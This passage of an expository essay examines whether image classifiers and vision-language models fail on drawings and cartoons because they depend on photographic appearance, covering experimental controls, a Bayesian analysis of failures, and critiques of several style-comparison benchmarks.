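| The readout fits only photographs | Keep the features fixed, train a new readout on some drawings and test it on others; repeat with an untrained network | The trained network recovers most of its accuracy, and the untrained one does much worse |
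| The model relies on features that the style removes | Smooth the fur in the photograph, and paint fur on the drawing, without moving any contours | The model now fails on the photograph and recognises the drawing |
| The model relies on background or framing | Cut the object out of the photograph and place it on a blank page like the drawing's; put the drawing into the photograph's background | The model fails on the cut-out photograph and recognises the drawing in its new setting |
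| The model has not learned the object | Apply all the controls above, and test photographs without the usual cues, such as a cow on a beach | The model still fails on the drawing, and also on the unusual photographs |

These explanations can overlap, so one control may restore only part of the lost accuracy. A cat drawn on a blank page lacks both fur texture and a familiar background such as a sofa, and accuracy might recover fully only if both are restored.

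The control for labels takes the least work because it uses only scores the network has already produced, but it requires a decision about how coarse the labels should be. Counting any member of the cat family as correct would give ResNet-50 credit for calling Piekniewski's inverted cat a jaguar, but not for calling another of his cats a dalmatian. Coarser labels also make lucky guesses more likely, so the photographs need to be scored with the same labels.

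Results from Kubilius and colleagues' two realistic image sets show why tests should control for the background separately. In the COCO photographs, the background was related to the object, while the 3D models had random backgrounds. The network did better relative to people on distorted COCO photographs than on distorted images of the 3D models. The researchers suspected that both people and the network used the background, and that the network used it more. A cartoon on a blank page lacks this cue.

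Singer and colleagues' results on accurate line drawings are unusually easy to interpret because their study included several of these controls. People could name the drawings, any dog breed counted as "dog", and even the photographs had no background. The first two explanations and the loss of a background can therefore account for very little of VGG-16's failure. The remaining explanations are reliance on features that the drawings lack and a mismatch in the later layers. Both probably contributed, because training on stylised photographs and retraining the later layers on drawings each raised the score.

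These two explanations may describe the same cause. If fur predicts the label well in photographs, training will give fur a large weight in the later layers, as in the invented example. The network then relies on texture because its readout was fitted to photographs. This would also explain why two different kinds of retraining both helped.

No single control can show that a model hasn't learned an object. Researchers can only rule out other explanations for the failure, as they did with Nim. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the object they tested, because a network that has never learned what distinguishes a stingray may still have learned a lot about teapots.

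The word "memorised" fits some of these explanations much better than others. If a network fails because the drawing is ambiguous or the label list is too fine, the failure is not evidence that it memorised anything. If it fails because the drawing has no fur, it has memorised training appearance in the sense used here. Relying on sofas to recognise cats is similar, but a sofa is part of the scene, and a cartoon could easily include one. A readout that works only on photographs is a mixed case, because the network as a whole depends on photographic appearance even though its earlier layers have features that would work for drawings.

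### Generalising without recognising drawings

Many networks both generalise and memorise, though people sometimes present the test as a choice between the two. VGG-16 named most of Singer and colleagues' photographs, which it could not have done just by looking up stored images, but it failed on most of the drawings.

These results don't conflict, because accuracy is always measured on images from a particular source. High accuracy on new photographs shows that a network has learned something that photographs of the same object share. This could be an outline, a texture, a typical background or a combination of these, and a drawing keeps only some of them. A network that relies on fur texture can therefore recognise unfamiliar cats in photographs with new angles and lighting, but fail on a drawing that leaves out the fur.

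Unfamiliar images differ in more than how strange they are, so a network can struggle with drawings yet cope with images that look stranger to people. The network that Kubilius and colleagues tested did about as well as people on many images cut into blocks and shuffled, although neither it nor its readout had trained on such images. It did worse than people on line drawings, even though a neat drawing of a dog looks far more normal to a person than a photograph of a dog in scrambled pieces. Someone who had seen only the line-drawing result might have concluded that the network couldn't handle anything unfamiliar.

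Memorised answers can also hide a general solution inside the same network. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small network trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network had already developed a method that worked for new sums, but memorised answers interfered with it until later training removed them. A wrong answer can therefore come from a network that also has the means to produce the right one, though this example doesn't show that image classifiers work the same way.

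VGG-16 can recognise many objects in photographs on a plain background, but it fails on most accurate drawings of the same objects, at least partly because it relies on texture. Explaining the failure by what the network's success depends on is more accurate than implying that the network stored its training images or learned nothing general about the objects.

### How much a failure should change one's mind

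*Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) makes the general point that performance constrains conclusions about competence only given well-supported assumptions about the test, the conditions and the system. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on those assumptions. For two competing hypotheses, it gives

odds after a failure = odds before × *P*(failure | tied to photographs) / *P*(failure | learned the object)

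The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model that relies on photographic appearance fails on a given drawing with probability 0.9, and a model that has learned features still present in the drawing fails with probability 0.3, because of its readout or its label list. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model relies on photographic appearance by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If the two hypotheses seemed equally likely before the test, the odds are now 3 to 1, and the probability that the model relies on photographic appearance has risen from 50% to 75%.

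Better controls make a failure more informative. Suppose a model that can't generalise to cartoons has a 0.9 probability of failing a test, and a model that can has a 0.3 probability. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model can't generalise by three. If coarser labels and a fairer readout reduced the second probability to 0.1 and left the first unchanged, a failure would multiply those odds by nine.

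Weak controls have the opposite effect. Suppose that a proportion *u* of the drawings are so ambiguous that any model would fail on them, and that nobody has checked which ones. Each probability of failure *p* then becomes

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *p*

The table shows what happens to the factor of three.

| Share of hopeless drawings | Failure if tied to photographs | Failure if it learned the object | Odds multiplied by | Probability of "tied to photographs", starting from 50% |
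|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.44 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.1 | 53% |

If half the drawings are too ambiguous for any model to classify, a failure is only weak evidence about whether the model generalises. The same is true of any other fault in the test that would make a model fail whether or not it generalises, such as a label list that omits the right answer.

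Failures on different drawings often share a cause, so testing more drawings reduces the effect of luck but adds less evidence than it would if the failures were independent. Three independent failures, each multiplying the odds that a model is tied to photographs by 3, would together multiply them by 27 and raise the probability from 50% to 96%. But suppose that 30% of models that have learned the object have a readout that fails on every drawing, and that the other 70% recognise them all. Suppose also that 90% of models tied to photographs fail on every drawing. Any number of failures then multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, the same as one failure.

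How much a failure shows also depends on the starting probability that the model relies on photographic appearance. If other evidence already puts this at 90%, as it might for a network with basic ImageNet training, one failure raises it to 96%. If the starting probability is 20%, the same failure raises it to 43%, so the model is still more likely than not to have learned the object.

The example also has only two hypotheses, which again limits the choice to generalising or memorising. A model might instead rely on local shape, such as realistic eyes and ears, and recognise accurate drawings but not simplified ones. Suppose such a model fails on a simplified cartoon with probability 0.6, and all three hypotheses start out equally likely. After a failure, the probability that the model is tied to photographs is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 50%, with 33% for local shape and 17% for having learned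 the object. With only the original two hypotheses, the probability that the model is tied to photographs would have been 75%.

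## Style tests of models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. An image encoder, often CLIP or a related model, extracts features from the image, and another layer converts them into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer based on both the question and the image.

Such a model isn't limited to ImageNet's labels, so it can call a picture "a dog in a comic book". But most question sets ask for more than a name. The model may have to recognise objects, read lettering and reason about what it finds, and it can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. If guessing is impossible and the steps succeed or fail independently, then

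*P*(right answer) = *P*(recognises the objects) × *P*(reads the text) × *P*(reasons correctly)

Suppose a model recognises the relevant objects in 95% of photographs and 85% of cartoons, and gets all the other steps right 30% of the time in both styles. It scores 28.5% on photographs and 25.5% on cartoons, so a 10-point difference in recognition becomes a 3-point difference in the score. Developers also rarely disclose their training data, so testers usually can't rule out style contamination.

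### School mathematics in three styles

*GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,319 written school mathematics problems into series of pictures, about four per problem. An image generator, GPT-Image-1, drew them in the style of Pixar's animated films, and people checked the results. In one problem, Violetta has $20 and wants crayons in five colours at $2 each. In the picture version, a shop assistant points to a price list that also includes an eraser and a pencil, and Violetta asks in a speech bubble how much change she will get.

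People solved 91% of the picture problems. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 95% of the written problems but only 30% of the picture versions. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in a later version of the paper, solved 59% of the picture versions.

To test the effect of style, the researchers redrew a small subset in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

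| Model | Pixar style | Ghibli style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.1 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.4 | 12.4 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that style has minimal influence. They don't give the size of the subset, but the smallest number of problems that fits all these percentages is 121. With 121 problems, GPT-4o would have solved 35 in the Ghibli style and 33 in the other. No model's scores would differ by more than two problems, and none of these differences exceeds chance. Even if GPT-4o's results changed on only two problems, both in favour of Ghibli, two changes would favour the same style half the time by chance.

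GPT-4o scored 29.7% on realistic images. That fits 30 correct answers out of 101 problems, so the comparison apparently used a slightly different set. The score differs from the Pixar score by 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 6 points if we treat the two sets as independent.

With so few problems, the test could also have missed a real effect. Suppose GPT-4o solved 13 of the 121 problems only in Ghibli style and 11 only in Pixar style. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 6 points in favour of Pixar to 10 points in favour of Ghibli. A 10-point difference would be large for a model that solves only 28% of the problems.

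Other tests in the paper suggest that style was not the main difficulty. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems when given only the text in the images, 30% when given the images themselves, and 55% when given written descriptions of the scenes, so it missed a lot of information in the pictures. But Yuan and colleagues describe errors that a model could also make with photographs, such as miscounting similar objects and misreading clocks and gauges.

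### Ambiguous sentences in two styles

A larger comparison did find a gap between styles, but it used different scenes for each. *LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026) tested whether models can use a picture to interpret an ambiguous sentence. "A horse and a bird flying", for example, can mean that both animals are flying or that only the bird is. The model sees the sentence and a picture, then chooses between two or three interpretations. The test has 700 sentences and 1,503 pictures, all of which the image generator DALL-E 3 made in either a cartoon or a photorealistic style.

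Lee and colleagues compared the styles only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| | Cartoon | Photorealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pictures | 83.4 | 92.2 |
| Sentences with every picture right | 67.3 | 84.3 |

The second measure detects models that ignore the picture, because a model that always chose the same interpretation of a two-way ambiguity would be right on half the pictures but never on both pictures for a sentence. The larger gap on this measure adds little evidence, though, because independent errors would produce about the same gap (0.834² is 0.70 and 0.922² is 0.85).

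The difference is too large to be due to chance. The paper says that about half the pictures are cartoons, but Gemini's overall score of 88.9% implies that about 38% are, or about 560 cartoons and 940 photorealistic pictures. With those counts, the 8.8-point gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

However, DALL-E 3 drew each interpretation once, in one style, so the cartoons and photorealistic pictures show different scenes. In the three hardest categories of ambiguity, Gemini got 84% of the pictures and 67% of the sentences right, compared with 93% and 86% in the other four. These figures are very close to its scores on cartoons and photorealistic pictures, respectively. Lee and colleagues don't break down the style scores by category, so a concentration of cartoons in the hard categories could explain the whole gap. There is no evidence of this, but drawing every scene in both styles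 would have ruled out this explanation.

Lee and colleagues suggest that models may do better on photorealistic images because natural images are common in their training data. If so, the gap should also appear when models only have to name objects, and it should be larger for rare styles and smaller for models trained on more cartoons. A comparison with one model, one cartoon style and undisclosed training data can't test any of these predictions.

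The cartoons may also have been less clear than the photorealistic pictures. Two people matched the pictures to their intended interpretations with 92.9% accuracy, but the paper doesn't give separate figures for the two styles. They could have scored lower on the cartoons, for example 88% against 96% on the photorealistic pictures. There is therefore good evidence that Gemini did worse on these cartoons, but only weak evidence that style was the reason.

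### Asking without the image

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing is Believing* that models could correctly answer over 15% of the questions in existing benchmarks of this kind without the image. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, while others relied on hints in the wording, as in "What is unusual about the color of the rose in this image?" Some models also had odd associations that happened to match the picture, such as one model's association of dolphins with the colour pink.

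ViSiP-Bench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, has 4,500 questions about unusual but possible scenes, such as a boy staring at a square watermelon. Its images include photorealistic, anime, oil-painting and science-fiction styles. Ma and colleagues report scores by model and by the kind of expectation the scene violates, but not by style. Mixing styles makes the overall score depend less on any one style, but it doesn't show whether the models do equally well on each.

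Their control is still useful for style tests. They ask each question with and without the image, using the same wording, and tell the model to guess if it can't see a picture. They exclude every question that the model answered correctly without the image. With the image, GPT-5.5 got 69.9% of the remaining questions right and repeated the wrong answer it had given without the image on 26.0%.

If a test asks the same questions about matched cartoons and photographs, guessing can't create a gap between the styles, but it can hide part of one. Let *g* be the share of questions that the model can answer without the image, and *s* its accuracy on the rest when it sees the image. Its score is

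*g* + (1 − *g*) × *s*

If *g* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.9 for photographs but 0.7 for cartoons, the scores are 94% and 82%. The gap is 12 points, although the model is 20 points worse on the cartoons when it has to use the image.

A control that removes the whole image can't show which part of it a model used. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether a given object was in a photograph. Without the image, accuracy fell to near chance. But when the researchers removed only the object, the models often still said it was there. On one benchmark, the models said "yes" for 93 to 99% of the original photographs, 67 to 94% when the object's pixels were blacked out, and 44 to 84% when the whole rectangle around it was covered. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six of the models still said "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases.

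Lan and colleagues conclude that a model can often produce the answer from the surrounding scene alone. The covered rectangles and the replacements are better evidence for this than the blacked-out pixels, which give ambiguous results because a black silhouette keeps the object's outline and the model may have recognised it. Style tests also need to control for the background, since a model might answer that a cartoon kitchen contains a kettle because kitchens usually do.

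### Recognising a knife and following the story

Question sets about actual cartoons rarely measure object recognition separately. In *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA*, Wu and Markchom (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about *Pororo*, a children's series, and *The Simpsons*. When the model answered directly, it scored 82% on *Pororo* and 84% on *The Simpsons*, with a language model grading its answers. When it described the picture before answering and checked its answer afterwards, it scored 84% and 88%.

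These scores are consistent with samples of 40 and 36 questions, or multiples of those numbers. If the samples were that small, the improvement on *The Simpsons* amounted to one and a half questions. Wu and Markchom start from the idea that cartoons pose special difficulties for models trained on natural images. But they include no matching photographs and no separate score for naming objects, so their results show that the model can answer many questions about cartoons, but not whether the cartoon style made any of them harder.

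Results on manga can look much worse. *Re:Verse* (Baranwal, Kataria and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 308 pages from 11 chapters of the manga *Re:Zero*. One task was to find the text on a page and match each line of dialogue to the right character. Three models found 17% to 29% of the text, and their accuracy in identifying the character was 0% to 1.1%. Baranwal and colleagues argue that models interpret single panels well but fail to follow causes and characters from one panel to the next.

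A model could see the characters and still score near zero on this task, because to attribute a line correctly it also has to find the speech bubble, work out who is speaking and know that character's name. The researchers also shrank the pages to 224 pixels along one side, which may have made small lettering unreadable. They tested mainly open models, partly because proprietary ones had probably seen such a popular manga in training.

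Asking separate questions about the same page would help to locate the failure. In one scene of *Re:Zero*, a man pulls a knife and Subaru, the hero, drops to his knees to beg for mercy. A tester could ask:

1. What is the man holding? This tests object recognition.
2. What do the speech bubbles say? This tests reading.
3. What do the lines around the blade mean, if the artist has drawn any? This tests knowledge of manga conventions.
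4. Why is Subaru kneeling? This tests whether the model follows the story.

Only the first question directly tests the cartoon argument. A model that answers "a knife" has recognised an object in a drawing, even if it can't explain why Subaru is kneeling. A model that answers only the fourth question may have inferred the answer from the dialogue or remembered the plot.

### A design that would isolate style

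A better test would show the same scenes in several styles and ask the model to name an object in each. *Self-Supervised Spatial Correspondence Across Modalities* (2025) comes close with a set of 500 images, made by having an image generator draw 50 descriptions in ten styles each, including photorealistic, anime, watercolour and pixel art. The paper uses the images to test whether models can find matching points in two pictures, but they could also be used to test question answering. Rendering one 3D scene with different shaders would keep the scene more consistent across styles, because the generator draws a new picture for each style.

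The question should be plain, such as "What is the object in the middle?", and the tester should decide in advance which answers to accept. The tester should also ask it without the image, and have people name the object in the same pictures. The test needs many more scenes than the mathematics comparison had. If the model answers correctly in only one of the two styles for 20% of the scenes, reliably detecting a 5-point gap in accuracy between the styles takes about 600 scenes.

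A small gap, even in a large, well-matched test, has two possible explanations. The model may have learned objects well enough to recognise them in any style, or it may have trained on so many styles that none of those in the test was new. Both explanations predict a small gap, so the result does little to show which is correct, though it is evidence against the model depending on photographic detail.

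The mathematics comparison can't distinguish between the first two explanations, even if the small gaps were measured accurately. GPT-Image-1 can imitate the Pixar and Ghibli styles, presumably because it trained on many such pictures, and the tested models may well have trained on similar ones.

Testing whether a model generalises broadly or depends on having seen each style requires styles that are new to it. An image generator is a poor source because it tends to produce styles it has learned. An artist or programmer could instead invent a style, for example by drawing every object with dashed outlines and a different pattern of dots for each level of brightness. When the images change from a familiar style to the invented one, a model that depends on having seen each style should lose much more accuracy than people do, while the loss for a model that generalises broadly should be closer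 to theirs. An intermediate result is likely, since even an invented style is only partly new.

Testers can also invent the object. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) tests models and people on novel visual references, and some of its pictures change in 20 fixed steps from photorealistic to a largely blank canvas. A tester could show a model a photorealistic picture of an invented object, give the object a made-up name, and ask which of several drawings shows the same thing. As long as the pictures stay private, the model can't have trained on them, so success would show that it can recognise a new object in a familiar style, even if its training data are secret.
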